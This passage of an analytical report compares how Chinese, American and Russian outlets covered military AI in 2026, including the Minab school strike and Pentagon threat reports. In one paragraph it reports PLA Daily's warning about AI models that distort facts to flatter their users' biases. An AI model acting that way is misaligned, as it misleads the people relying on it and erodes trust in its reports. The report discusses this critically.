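The defence ministry posted Jiang's remarks on its WeChat account in Chinese with an English translation. Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026) reported them in English the same day. The three versions differ in how harsh the warning sounds.

| Point | Ministry's Chinese text | Ministry's English text | Xinhua's English report |
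|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the Pentagon | Defence Department | Department of War | Department of War |
| First fault | Unlimited militarisation of AI | Unrestricted application of AI by the military | Same as the ministry's English |
| *The Terminator* | Could become reality | Could "one day come true" | Not mentioned |
| Human control | Humans must direct military AI | Also requires human control of all relevant weapon systems | Opens with both requirements |
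| What China opposes | Absolute military hegemony | Absolute military dominance | Absolute military dominance |

The Chinese text uses *baquan*, usually translated as "hegemony", a word the Party has used against the United States for decades. "Dominance" is milder and less recognisable as a slogan. The English text also adds a clause on control of weapons, which sounds like a rule that would bind China too. The Chinese text has only the broader principle that humans should direct military AI.

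This fits Ellis's account of tailoring but is only weak evidence for it. A translator may have added the clause to explain an awkward Chinese phrase, and the ministry posted the two versions together, so it was hardly hiding one from readers of the other. Still, the differences show why an analyst should not base an argument about Chinese commitments on the English text.

Foreign readers mostly heard about the ministry's reference to *The Terminator*. AFP's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026) opened with a "Terminator"-like future and quoted the ministry's English wording. Xinhua had left out the reference, the line most likely to alarm Americans, and opened with China's support for human control. If the omission was deliberate, Beijing cared more about looking responsible abroad than about frightening its rival. It is equally possible that one editor disliked the reference.

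### A school in Minab and a Chinese ship

Later in the year, Chinese outlets could point to specific mistakes. The most serious was an air strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February, the first day of the war. CCTV News' *美军AI系统被指致伊朗小学遭袭 日本仍计划引入引争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), gave the death toll as at least 175, most of them children. The editors wrote in the headline that an American AI system was accused of causing the strike.

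CCTV reported that the intended target was a Revolutionary Guards base next to the school. The school had been separate from the base for ten years, but American databases were out of date, so the Maven Smart System still listed the building as a target. CCTV also reported that Maven included Anthropic's Claude model.

Much of this agrees with other accounts. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* cites investigations by four Western news organisations, which concluded that American forces had most likely carried out the strike, and a preliminary inquiry that blamed outdated intelligence. But CCTV's headline went further than the evidence in its report. Old data can send a missile to the wrong building whether a person or a program reads it, so the known facts do not establish that the outcome would have been different without AI. One of CCTV's own interviewees,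 the British academic Craig Jones, blamed US Central Command for failing to check that its intelligence was current.

The broader charge that the American military relied heavily on AI is sound. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had mostly worked as programmed but that the people using them might have been unable to keep up, a criticism of commanders as much as of software.

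CCTV returned to Minab in late August, half a year later, because the defence ministry of Japan, an American ally close to China, was considering buying Maven. As with the border complaints against Vietnam in 1978, the stated grievance may not be the main one. Beijing has an obvious interest in preventing Japan from acquiring such a system, and the school gave CCTV a powerful argument against the purchase.

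The other mistake involved China directly. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an English-language *Global Times* article from 20 September, retold a report by the American network CNN. That spring, an American analyst had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the resulting intelligence report described it as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air and troops were preparing to board when a closer review found the error.

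*Global Times* often attacks Washington harshly, but Feng's article is restrained, even though the story offered an easy opportunity for attack. Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University, told the newspaper that the two countries needed mechanisms to stop technical failures from turning into security crises, and that these need not involve sharing algorithms or military models. The timing may explain the tone. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United States"), note that the two presidents had agreed in May to hold government talks on AI. Carothers found that *People's Daily* softened its criticism when Beijing was pursuing better relations. An analyst who judged Chinese concern by the harshness of the language would have underrated this story, because the danger to Chinese sailors was real.

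### Columns for foreigners, a rebuttal for readers at home

*China Daily*, the state's main English-language newspaper, has more room for argument than a ministry statement. In a signed column in its 1 April global edition, *Do we want a world in which algorithms hold the trigger?*, Li (2026) accused Washington of hypocrisy for trying to punish Anthropic over its limits on military use. Li asked who would be held accountable if a machine mistook a school bus for a missile launcher, and called for a binding treaty and a moratorium on unreliable systems. The column is unranked, and its jokes and references to Silicon Valley are meant for Western readers. Li never mentions China's own military AI, and comes closest in a remark that "some other major players" are preparing for the worst.

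On 6 August Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of *Global Times*, published a response to a *Foreign Affairs* article by Sulmeyer, a former American assistant secretary of defence for cyber policy. Sulmeyer had written in late July that China was close to having an AI model comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and that such models might soon let a single attacker do widespread physical damage without firing a shot. He thought China could use AI against Taiwan or to threaten water, power and transport systems. *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”* (2026) ("Former US defence official writes article hyping 'China AI threat'") answered him through an interview with Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing.

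Wang said the article revealed American anxiety, because China had broken an American monopoly on AI. Wang also said the accusation that China might use AI as a weapon was "a thief crying 'stop thief'", since there were countless reports of the American military using AI models against Iran. Huanqiu added that this use had caused heavy civilian casualties. It contrasted the American record with a Chinese-backed World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries had signed on 16 July.

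None of this deals with whether a Chinese model could do what Sulmeyer described, and the Huanqiu article never mentions the PLA. Much of it is about commercial competition, including praise for a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, from senior figures at OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Few Huanqiu readers will have seen the *Foreign Affairs* article, so most got its claims and the rebuttal together. This fits the mobilization reading well. Wang's one concession was that China's policy of releasing models for anyone to use brings security risks that China should face. This is the most informative sentence in the interview because it runs against the purpose of the Huanqiu article.

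On the same day, *China Daily* made a similar case to foreigners in an editorial, *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026). It said that American politicians presented Chinese AI as a danger while letting American companies build on it, and that they found this easier than confronting a strong competitor. The editorial is mostly about civilian AI. Editors may have had a common instruction, or may only have been reacting to the same three weeks of news about Kimi K3. Either way, the two texts should count as little more than one piece of evidence. They also suggest that the complaint about military AI is part of a larger argument over which country leads in AI.

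Some Chinese coverage emphasised what American military AI can do rather than criticising it. Chuanguan News, a news site in Sichuan province, described the US–Iran conflict as the first in which armed forces had used large AI models at the centre of combat command, in an article titled *深度运用于美伊冲突，AI是否正在改变战争？* ("Deeply used in the US–Iran conflict, is AI changing war?"). *The US factor in Chinese perceptions of militarized AI* (2025) found a similar attitude in Chinese scholarship, which treats the United States as both a benchmark and a role model.

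### The eagle and the Persian cats

State media also responded to the Iran war with animation. Associated Press' *China state media turns to AI to tell its story* describes a five-minute CCTV film in the style of a martial arts classic. A white eagle in royal dress, representing the United States, laughs wickedly and sends an army against Persian cats in black cloaks, who lose their leader, vow to fight on and close a vital trade route. Xinhua had released related videos in February and March. In one, an eagle in military uniform sings about taking whatever it wants, a reference to Trump's threat to take over Greenland. In another, an eagle puts small birds in a cage for their own security.

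CCTV's film accuses the United States of hegemony but does not present a Chinese policy alongside the accusation. Because a film has no official speaker, it cannot be placed in the ranking of statements. The film first became popular in China, then reached English speakers after a user of X added subtitles and drew more than a million views in a few days. Shi Anbin, a professor at Tsinghua University, told the Associated Press that state media use such videos to reach young people around the world.

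CCTV made the film with AI, but nothing in the Associated Press' description of it concerns AI weapons. A researcher who searched Chinese media for "AI", "Iran" and "United States" would find stories about the film along with reports on Maven, and could easily overstate how much attention the weapons get. The same search would find *“AI垃圾宣传时代”，美伊信息战如何过招* ("The age of AI slop propaganda: how the US and Iran fight their information war"; Feng and Liu, 2026), a Chinese-language *Global Times* feature about cheap AI-made videos as a means of persuasion. It reports a widespread view abroad that Iran had beaten the better-funded Americans at this kind of persuasion.

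### Four recurring claims

Critics in these texts make four claims about the United States, and each has a precedent in the three narratives that Carothers found in *People's Daily*.

| Claim | 2026 examples | Older narrative | Reading it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recklessness: Americans trust unreliable machines | Jiang Bin, CCTV News, Feng, Li | Dangerous hegemon | Threat perception, if the danger is to China |
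| Hegemony: they use AI to dominate others | Mao Ning, Jiang Bin, the animations | Dangerous hegemon | Mobilization |
| Hypocrisy: they accuse others of what they do | Li, Huanqiu, China Daily | Poor values | Mobilization |
| Anxiety: they are afraid of losing to China | Huanqiu, China Daily | Decline | Mobilization |

These claims are old, so finding them in a story about AI is weak evidence of what Beijing thinks about AI. *People's Daily* called the United States reckless over Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2019, a CGTN host asked whether Americans were "scared" of Chinese AI, long before Wang said Americans were anxious. Editors could have made the same charges about almost any new American weapon.

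An analyst looking for signs of fear should start with the details that have no precedent, since each involves a specific risk to China. These are software that searches Chinese power grids for weak points, a Chinese ship that troops nearly boarded because of a chatbot, and a Japanese plan to buy Maven.

The claim that the United States is anxious may not signal Chinese confidence, since a nervous government might also call its rival frightened to reassure its public. These critics also describe American military AI as powerful, widely used and prone to error.

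Some of the material fits none of the three readings well. Li's treaty, Jiang's role for the United Nations and the new organisation with 29 founding members are all appeals to third countries. They may be meant to make China look like the better partner in writing rules for AI. China could compete for influence in this way without fearing American weapons or wanting to stir up its own public.

The texts give little support to the escalation reading. None of them pairs a demand with a threat, though Mao's "all measures necessary" comes closest. American officials do take Chinese messaging seriously. The Associated Press cites State Department cables that call campaigns by foreign state media a "direct threat" to national security, but those cables are about anti-American messaging in general.

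### Could the objections be sincere?

The ethical objections may be sincere even though they are convenient for China. The United Nations papers in Ellis's bibliography show that China has been submitting its views on autonomous weapons since 2018, so it did not invent its concern to exploit the Iran war.

Chinese military writers also warn their own side. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reported in June that *PLA Daily* had called for action against AI models that distort facts to suit their users' biases. Dang, in *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters*, reported that the newspaper had, in a separate analysis, warned of the risk of "indiscriminate killings" by humanoid combat robots and urged the military to study the ethics and law of using them. These warnings suggest that the newspaper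 does not cover military AI only to embarrass Washington.

Some Chinese experts make practical proposals too. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Anthropic and the Risks of AI Military Applications and Their Governance* (2026) reproduces a *China Daily* report in which Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University rejects "an abstract call for a total ban". Sun prefers graded limits that states could verify, starting with human control over the most dangerous lethal uses, but admits that verification is hard because AI is not a weapon that inspectors can count. Sun's centre at Tsinghua has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019. This sustained effort suggests that the interest in limits is more than a talking point, although university scholars do not speak for the PLA.

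The main evidence against sincerity is China's own conduct. RAND (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals with PLA ties and describes an AI programme that supports the goal of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century. Baptista (2026) reported that Chinese military researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. Less than four months earlier, *China Daily* had praised Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its model without limits. Ellis also lists news reports that China did not endorse a 2024 blueprint for military AI that about 60 countries endorsed, and that neither China nor the United States joined a joint declaration in February 2026.

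The warnings in *PLA Daily* are decent evidence that some Chinese officers think military AI is unreliable and might cause a disaster. An army has selfish reasons to worry about software that flatters its commanders, because it could lose a battle by trusting it. The public evidence is much weaker that Chinese officials think China should accept limits on its own weapons for ethical reasons. Ellis finds that Chinese diplomats contest the definition of an autonomous weapon, and a government can support a ban without giving up any weapon it wants to build if the definition excludes those weapons.

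## What American government outlets and the wider US press say about Chinese and Russian AI

American accounts of Chinese and Russian military AI come from federal broadcasters such as VOA, documents that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies publish, and private media, which report official claims and sometimes do their own investigations. Foreign analysts who treat these sources as "the American media" mix statements that commit the government with statements that don't. Washington has no equivalent of *People's Daily*, so analysts have to rank American statements by who made them instead of by newspaper format.

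### The Pentagon's report on China

Congress has required an annual report on the Chinese armed forces for 25 years. The latest, the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025*, came out on 23 December 2025 and mostly describes events of 2024. Because the report is mandatory, its publication was not a sign of new alarm.

The executive summary mentions military AI in part of one sentence, alongside biotechnology and hypersonic missiles, and the last chapter covers it in more detail. According to the Pentagon, China invested in 2024 in AI for uncrewed vehicles, intelligence analysis, help with command decisions, cyber operations and information campaigns. Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the gap with the leading American language models. Such models could help the PLA write code for cyber operations, answer commanders' questions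 or tailor propaganda to particular audiences. The PLA gets access to civilian advances through "military-civil fusion", a policy of moving technology and money between the two sectors through conferences, research funds and state laboratories. This part of the report mentions Russia mainly because the PLA is studying how both sides in Ukraine use AI and drones.

Some of the chapter makes the PLA look less formidable. According to the chapter, the PLA was still working out its theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare, and China was behind the West in the most advanced graphics chips. The Pentagon would have little reason to include this if it wanted only to frighten Congress. Including it still partly serves the Pentagon's interest, because a Chinese lag in chips also helps the case for keeping American chips out of China.

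The chapter offers little evidence about military AI. It names two Chinese chip companies that received local government money and a maker of brain implants that has worked with a PLA hospital, but it names no AI system that the PLA has fielded and gives no test results. It also predicts that better microchips will "almost certainly" support "unbridled sense-making", a claim nobody could check. Members of Congress can ask for classified evidence, so Pentagon officials have some reason not to invent things. But the pages on AI deserve less trust than those on ships and aircraft, which analysts can count. The Pentagon's *Soviet Military Power* had a similar weakness in the 1980s, when it was mostly right about hardware but badly wrong about a laser.

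Procurement records are a firmer source. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of notices from 2023 and 2024 in which the PLA invited bids for equipment. A notice shows what some part of the PLA wanted to buy, but not whether it got the equipment or whether the equipment worked.

The Pentagon's chapter most directly supports controls on trade and investment. It warns that Chinese developers with links to the PLA still buy American components and that some receive American money. The preface, by contrast, describes relations with China as stronger than they have been in years, promises more contact between the two armed forces, and denies any wish to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China". An editor in Beijing could present American policy as reassuring by quoting the preface or as threatening by quoting the executive summary, and either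 quotation would be accurate.

### Other official claims in 2026

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) on 18 March, less than three weeks into the war with Iran. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes the assessment's description of China as "the most capable competitor" in AI. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, adds that the agencies believe Beijing wants to overtake the United States by 2030, and that AI has already influenced targeting in recent wars.

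The assessment gives AI its own section, ahead of the one on military threats. But the agencies' list of top concerns for American territory begins with organised crime, drugs and migration, and their foreword warns against thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States. A headline calling AI a top threat is fair but leaves out how many other threats the agencies also rank highly.

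In the 2025 edition, the agencies said that the PLA probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and support attack networks, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Defense One noticed that the 2026 edition left out disinformation. The Pentagon had listed information campaigns among China's military uses of AI only three months earlier, so the omission probably reflects priorities in Washington more than a change in Chinese plans.

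Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, expected the agencies' assessment to pressure the government to reconsider cuts to research budgets and its investment in AI and chips. This is a forecast of how people would use the assessment, and the agencies may not have written the assessment for that purpose.

Individual officials are more open about wanting money. In August 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said at an AI event held by the conservative news site Breitbart that China could overtake the United States in technology. This concedes weakness, but Michael runs the part of the Pentagon that develops new technology and has an obvious interest in people concluding that it needs more support.

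Russian state media soon repeated the remark. The Russian-language agency RIA Novosti wrote in its headline that the Pentagon had "said" China could pull ahead. Sputnik, which belongs to the same state organisation, told Chinese readers that the Pentagon had "admitted" it, which made a domestic argument for spending sound like a confession. Sputnik's report also mentioned Drone Dominance, an American programme to field large numbers of cheap attack drones.

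The Pentagon makes the appeal for money less subtly on social media. Nandkumar and an anonymous co-author describe a video from May 2026 in which Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, argues for building "the weapons of the future". In one scene, a cartoon Iranian leader on crutches tries to fire a drone, misses and falls over. As Hegseth turns to investment in military AI, an autonomous army gathers in the background, and a drone blows up a cave marked with an Iranian flag. The video portrays Iran as too feeble to aim a drone but threatening enough to justify an army of robots, which makes little sense as an assessment of Iran but works as an advertisement for military AI.

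These texts differ greatly in the evidence behind them.

| Date | Text | Claim about a rival | Basis offered | What it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2025 | Annual report on China | The PLA is investing in AI for many military uses | Summary of trends, with a few companies named | Limits on exports and investment |
| 18 March 2026 | Threat assessment | China is the strongest competitor in AI | The agencies' joint judgement | Research and chip funding |
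| May 2026 | Hegseth's video | Iran is hostile and inept | Cartoons | New weapons, including military AI |
| August 2026 | Michael's remarks | China could overtake the United States | One official's opinion | Pentagon technology programmes |

The mobilization reading fits the video and Michael's remarks well. The two formal documents are better evidence of what American officials believe, although both also reach Congress, which decides the budget.

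### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Terrill (2026) notes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, but the order applies the new name to all AI, including software that sorts drone footage.

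The order makes it easier to see which outlets follow official language. On 20 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted Bessent using the term "SI". Reuters kept "AI" in its headline, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). VOA belongs to a federal agency, so a switch to "SI" in its reports might show only that its editors were following the order.

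Beijing responded politely to the new name, "super intelligence". American officials had used it at a briefing on 25 September, before Trump signed the order, and the Chinese foreign ministry said the next day that China "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CRI, a Chinese state broadcaster, carried the same message in a headline for Serbian readers. The two presidents had just met, which again suggests that Chinese criticism softens when relations improve.

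Chinese commentators had more freedom. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises an article by the scholar Jiang Yuhao, who saw the new name as American hype and argued that it would not make AI raise productivity outside the technology industry. Mei Yang (2026), in *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* ("From 'artificial intelligence' to 'super intelligence'"), took the change more seriously, as part of an American effort to turn AI into a national project of strategic competition.

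Because of the order, a search for "artificial intelligence" will miss some federal texts from late September 2026 onwards. A graph of the results could appear to show official interest in AI falling when only the name had changed.

### How private media use official claims

Private outlets covered the Pentagon's China report differently. Deseret News (2026), a newspaper in Utah, reprinted the report's summary sentence about military AI word for word. DefenseScoop, a trade publication, repeated the report's list of Chinese uses of AI and added that defence officials and analysts think newer AI makes fake content easier to produce. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) mentioned AI only briefly, but cited Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, on the report's nuclear findings. Zhao suggested that China might be building warheads more slowly because it currently feels less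 threatened by the United States.

All three depend on one Pentagon document and add almost nothing to what it says about Chinese AI. Wire stories also spread a single source across many outlets, so a count of articles would treat each reprint as new evidence. The Singaporean site AsiaOne ran the Reuters report on Bessent's claim, and BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say* gave Philippine readers much the same account of the 2025 threat assessment as Dawn gave Pakistani ones.

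Original reporting can be far more specific than the AI pages of the Pentagon's report. In October 2025 the Taipei Times (2025) carried a Reuters investigation based on hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. It described the P60, a military vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco that uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and can carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Norinco and Party officials were promoting the vehicle, however, so part of what Reuters found was Chinese advertising.

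### Counting the race

Researchers began measuring how American media frame AI well before current models existed. Their figures are dated, but they show what people said in years of talk about an "AI race".

CSET's *Mainframes* (2020) covered more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. CSET looked for what it called the competition frame, which presents AI as a race between countries or companies, and sorted each use by whether the writer wanted to motivate a change, explain the state of the world or criticise the idea of a race. Most writers used the frame to explain, but a growing share used it to motivate or criticise. In the United States, the people most associated with using it to motivate change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Pentagon, while those abroad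 most often came from the French and Russian governments.

This gives some support to the mobilization reading, because people seeking budgets were prominent among those who cited the race as a reason to act. But this argument was more common in Defense One, which mixes news with opinion, than in Reuters, so an analyst who read only the specialist military press would overestimate how much of American journalism was advocacy.

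In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. To detect four frames, they searched for telltale phrases, such as "arms race" close to a mention of AI.

| Frame | How it presents AI | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
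| Competition | A race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | A replacement for human workers | 688 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | A source of great wealth | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | Weapons that choose targets unsupervised | 480 | 0.2% |

The competition frame was the most common, and Imbrie and colleagues worried that general news outlets were converging on it. But only 2.6% of the AI articles used any of the four frames, and much of the rest was ordinary business news. The true share was probably higher, because phrase searches miss articles that describe a race in other words. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that talk of a race with China dominated American coverage of AI.

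PR Newswire, a service that distributes companies' press releases, used the competition frame most often, with 380 occurrences. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounted for 509, or 30% of all occurrences. Many of these releases were presumably about companies competing for customers. *The New York Times* used the Killer Robots frame 121 times and the competition frame 105 times, while *Forbes*, a business magazine, used the Killer Robots frame 43 times and the competition frame 230 times.

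The Killer Robots frame reached its largest share of AI coverage in 2015, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants to ban such weapons, was especially active. Campaigners may have raised that share even if no government was developing or fielding a new weapon, so the timing of American stories about autonomous weapons is a poor guide to how worried officials are.

Nguyen and Hekman (2022) compared 3,055 articles on AI from *The Washington Post* and the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. They combined manual coding with software that picks out names and matches words against a dictionary. Both newspapers portrayed AI as powerful and versatile, but the *Post* was more critical of it, while the *Morning Post* presented it more as a source of economic growth and global influence. Critical coverage of AI in an American newspaper may therefore reflect a general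 wariness of the technology, with China as one example. Neither newspaper is a state outlet like *PLA Daily*, so the comparison is weak evidence of what either government wanted readers to think.

Critics of the race story argue that some American coverage presents the race as a clash of civilisations, with the Chinese as devious or brutal, and that it repeats American fears of Japanese industry in the 1980s. They also link such attitudes to the treatment of scientists of Chinese descent under the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against Chinese spying that ran from 2018 to 2022. These counts cannot capture such themes, and close reading can show that they exist but not how common they are. Where they do appear, the hostility is older than the technology, so an analyst should not mistake it for fear of a particular Chinese system.

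### How to compare the two sides fairly

Matched samples would make it easier to compare Chinese and American stories about military AI. *Emotional Geopolitics of War* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides a model, although its subject is the war in Ukraine. It uses 4,997 articles from CGTN and 4,975 from VOA, published between 24 February 2022 and 28 August 2023. Three researchers assigned each article one dominant emotion or marked it as neutral. To check consistency, all three coded the same 15% of the articles, and agreement was strong (0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

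CGTN was neutral in 49.5% of its articles and VOA in 20.1%. VOA more often expressed hope (48.3%, against 33.1% for CGTN), fear (22.5% against 12.6%) and anger (5.5% against 2.6%). State Media Monitor classed VOA's parent agency as independent for most of that period. The broadcaster with more editorial freedom was therefore also the more emotional one, so calm language evidently does not prove that an outlet is independent. Qiu and colleagues warn that CGTN's neutral tone can coexist with a slanted choice of topics.

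The emotion codes also depend on the coders' judgement. They classed a VOA headline about Russia stepping up its attacks as hopeful because the article called Kyiv "defiant". They put a CGTN report that Western sanctions were raising fuel prices under fear. The "fear" code means that an article describes something frightening, and is not evidence that a government is afraid.

A study of military AI could keep the paired samples and the check on consistency, but would need several changes:

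1. Choose events that both sides covered, and include some in which the AI was Chinese. The United States and China were both outsiders in Ukraine, whereas a story about Maven puts one of them in the dock.
2. Search for "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as well as "AI", along with the names of particular systems.
3. Record who is speaking, which system the article describes, what evidence it gives, who would be in danger, and what policy it recommends. These details bear on the three readings more directly than emotion does.
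4. Hide the outlet's name from the coders where possible.
5. Code the same outlets' stories about a rival's missiles or warships too. Without that comparison, nobody could tell hostility to AI from hostility to the rival.
6. Treat VOA before and after the political takeover of 2025 as two different outlets.

The last change may be the hardest, because VOA now publishes much less. If 20% of one outlet's stories recommended new weapons and 30% of the other's did, researchers would need about 290 relevant articles from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. VOA may not have published that many on rivals' military AI since 2025. Researchers could use the Pentagon's press releases for the American side, but the fair comparison would then be with China's defence ministry rather than CGTN.

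### Can a plural press signal for a government?

The average tone of private American coverage is weak evidence of what Washington intends, because outlets contradict one another and the government. *Forbes* and *The New York Times* emphasised different frames, and no official decided how much attention each frame received.

The objection is much weaker for officials whose words appear in private media. Bessent announced the agreement with Xi on CNBC, and Michael spoke at an event run by Breitbart. Their statements would have carried the same authority on VOA because it came from their offices. In a rough ranking of American statements by authority, presidential orders and formal Pentagon documents come first, followed by named officials speaking on the record. Bodies such as the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) rank lower. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026)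 covers AI, but the commission advises Congress and does not speak for the president.

A free press can make official statements more credible, because journalists may expose false ones. *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats* (Tucker, 2026) criticised a Pentagon report to Congress for masking depleted arsenals. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman need not worry that *PLA Daily* will do the same. This scrutiny may do little to make claims about Chinese AI more credible, since American reporters can check US arsenals more easily than PLA laboratories. In the late 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, despite having a free press.

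The variety of voices also creates a risk. In September 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that a former national security official wanted Washington to consider attacking Chinese data centres to stop China from developing human-level AI. An American reader would see a private citizen with a provocative idea, much as RAND treated Hu Xijin's tweet about Australian bases as noise. But one of RAND's six questions about Chinese threats is whether trusted intermediaries, such as former officials, have passed on the same message. A Chinese planner who applied those questions to the United States would have to find out whether anyone still in office agreed with the proposal.

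## What Russian and Iranian outlets say about American and Israeli military AI

Russian troops in Ukraine face drones and software that Western countries helped to supply, and in 2026 American and Israeli forces used AI to find targets across Iran. Unlike Chinese editors, Russian and Iranian editors write about weapons their own side has faced in combat. Their stories might therefore contain more specific fears, but nobody seems to have counted the stories.

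As with the Chinese coverage of 2026, the evidence is a few texts from particular dates, which can't show how often an outlet makes a claim. The sample also leans towards unusual claims, because foreign news agencies pick up what surprises them. An Iraqi agency reported that Iran's Tasnim had credited the enemy with superior tactics, but it would probably have ignored another Tasnim denunciation of the enemy.

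### A Chinese argument under a Russian byline

On 24 September 2026, the day President Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House, the Russian outlet Sputnik published *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), an article about an American dispute over AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked AI companies to slow down for safety, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had expressed similar views. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had replied that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Several experts in the article said that both camps' real aim was to hold China back and preserve American technological hegemony.

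The experts had some evidence, since Amodei had also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and for action against Chinese laboratories accused of distillation (training one model on another's output). But their argument has a flaw. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, said both that the talk of slowing down was a way to put pressure on China and that no company would really slow down. If so, the talk could hold China back only if Chinese companies took it more seriously than American ones did. The experts also counted both speeding up and slowing down as containment, so it is hard to think of an American position they would have judged differently.

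A Sputnik article about American AI first appeared in *Global Times*, according to its last line. This explains why all the named experts are Chinese and none discusses Russia or weapons. The headline attributes the claim only to "Experts", and the byline is Sputnik International, so software that sorts articles by byline would record the article as a Russian story.

The article is evidence that a Russian editor was willing to spread a Chinese complaint. The editor may have wanted to remind readers of American hostility to China on the day of a friendly summit, or the site may have needed something to publish. Either could be true even if Russians do not fear American AI.

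Other Russian outlets take arguments from Americans and write their own headlines for them. InoSMI, a site in the same state organisation as Sputnik, translates foreign articles into Russian. On 5 July it ran a *Foreign Affairs* article under a headline meaning "The US is already losing the war of the future: its superiority is over". InoSMI's shorter title for the same text, "Losing the war of the future", is less triumphant. RIA Novosti and Sputnik did something similar in August with Emil Michael's remarks about China.

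According to InoSMI's summary, the *Foreign Affairs* article argues that computing power, AI algorithms and swarms now win wars, and that numbers of soldiers and aircraft carriers matter less. If that is right, it is awkward for Russia, which has plenty of soldiers but little computing power. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Kremlin’s Information Warfare* puts the 2025 budget of Russia's federal AI project at 7.7 billion roubles, about a quarter of what the state budget gave the television network RT in 2024. Most Russian spending on military AI is secret, so the true gap between AI spending and RT's funding is smaller or may not exist. Even so, the translation could worry a Russian officer more than the headline suggests.

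Reports about weapons that Russian soldiers face in Ukraine would be better evidence of fear than translated essays. An example would be an article in *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the Russian defence ministry's newspaper, explaining how to jam a particular Ukrainian drone that finds targets by itself. Russian specialists may also fear uses of AI other than weapons. The same Ukrainian organisation, which is not neutral, reports that experts at a Moscow diplomatic university expect Western AI to be used to influence Russian public opinion.

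### How to test for borrowing

In *A Special Operation*, Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric (2022) measured how much Chinese state outlets took from Russian ones around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. They collected 11,359 English-language articles about Ukraine from 1 January to 15 April, of which 3,251 came from seven Chinese state outlets. They then looked for references to TASS, RIA Novosti, RT and Sputnik, and checked by hand that the Chinese outlet had used the Russian one as a source, not just mentioned it. They did the same for the outlets' posts on Twitter and Weibo, a Chinese social network.

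| Chinese outlet | Articles on Ukraine | Russian citations per 100 articles | Russian citations on Weibo | Russian citations on Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *China Daily* | 1,044 | 6.5 | 65 | 12 |
| CGTN | 966 | 4.7 | 69 | 468 |
| China News Service | 702 | 3.7 | 142 | 36 |
| Xinhua | 430 | 8.1 | 35 | 21 |
| *Global Times* | 367 | 7.4 | 395 | 33 |
| *People's Daily* | 286 | 4.9 | 6 | 65 |
| CCTV | 107 | 5.6 | 11 | 3 |

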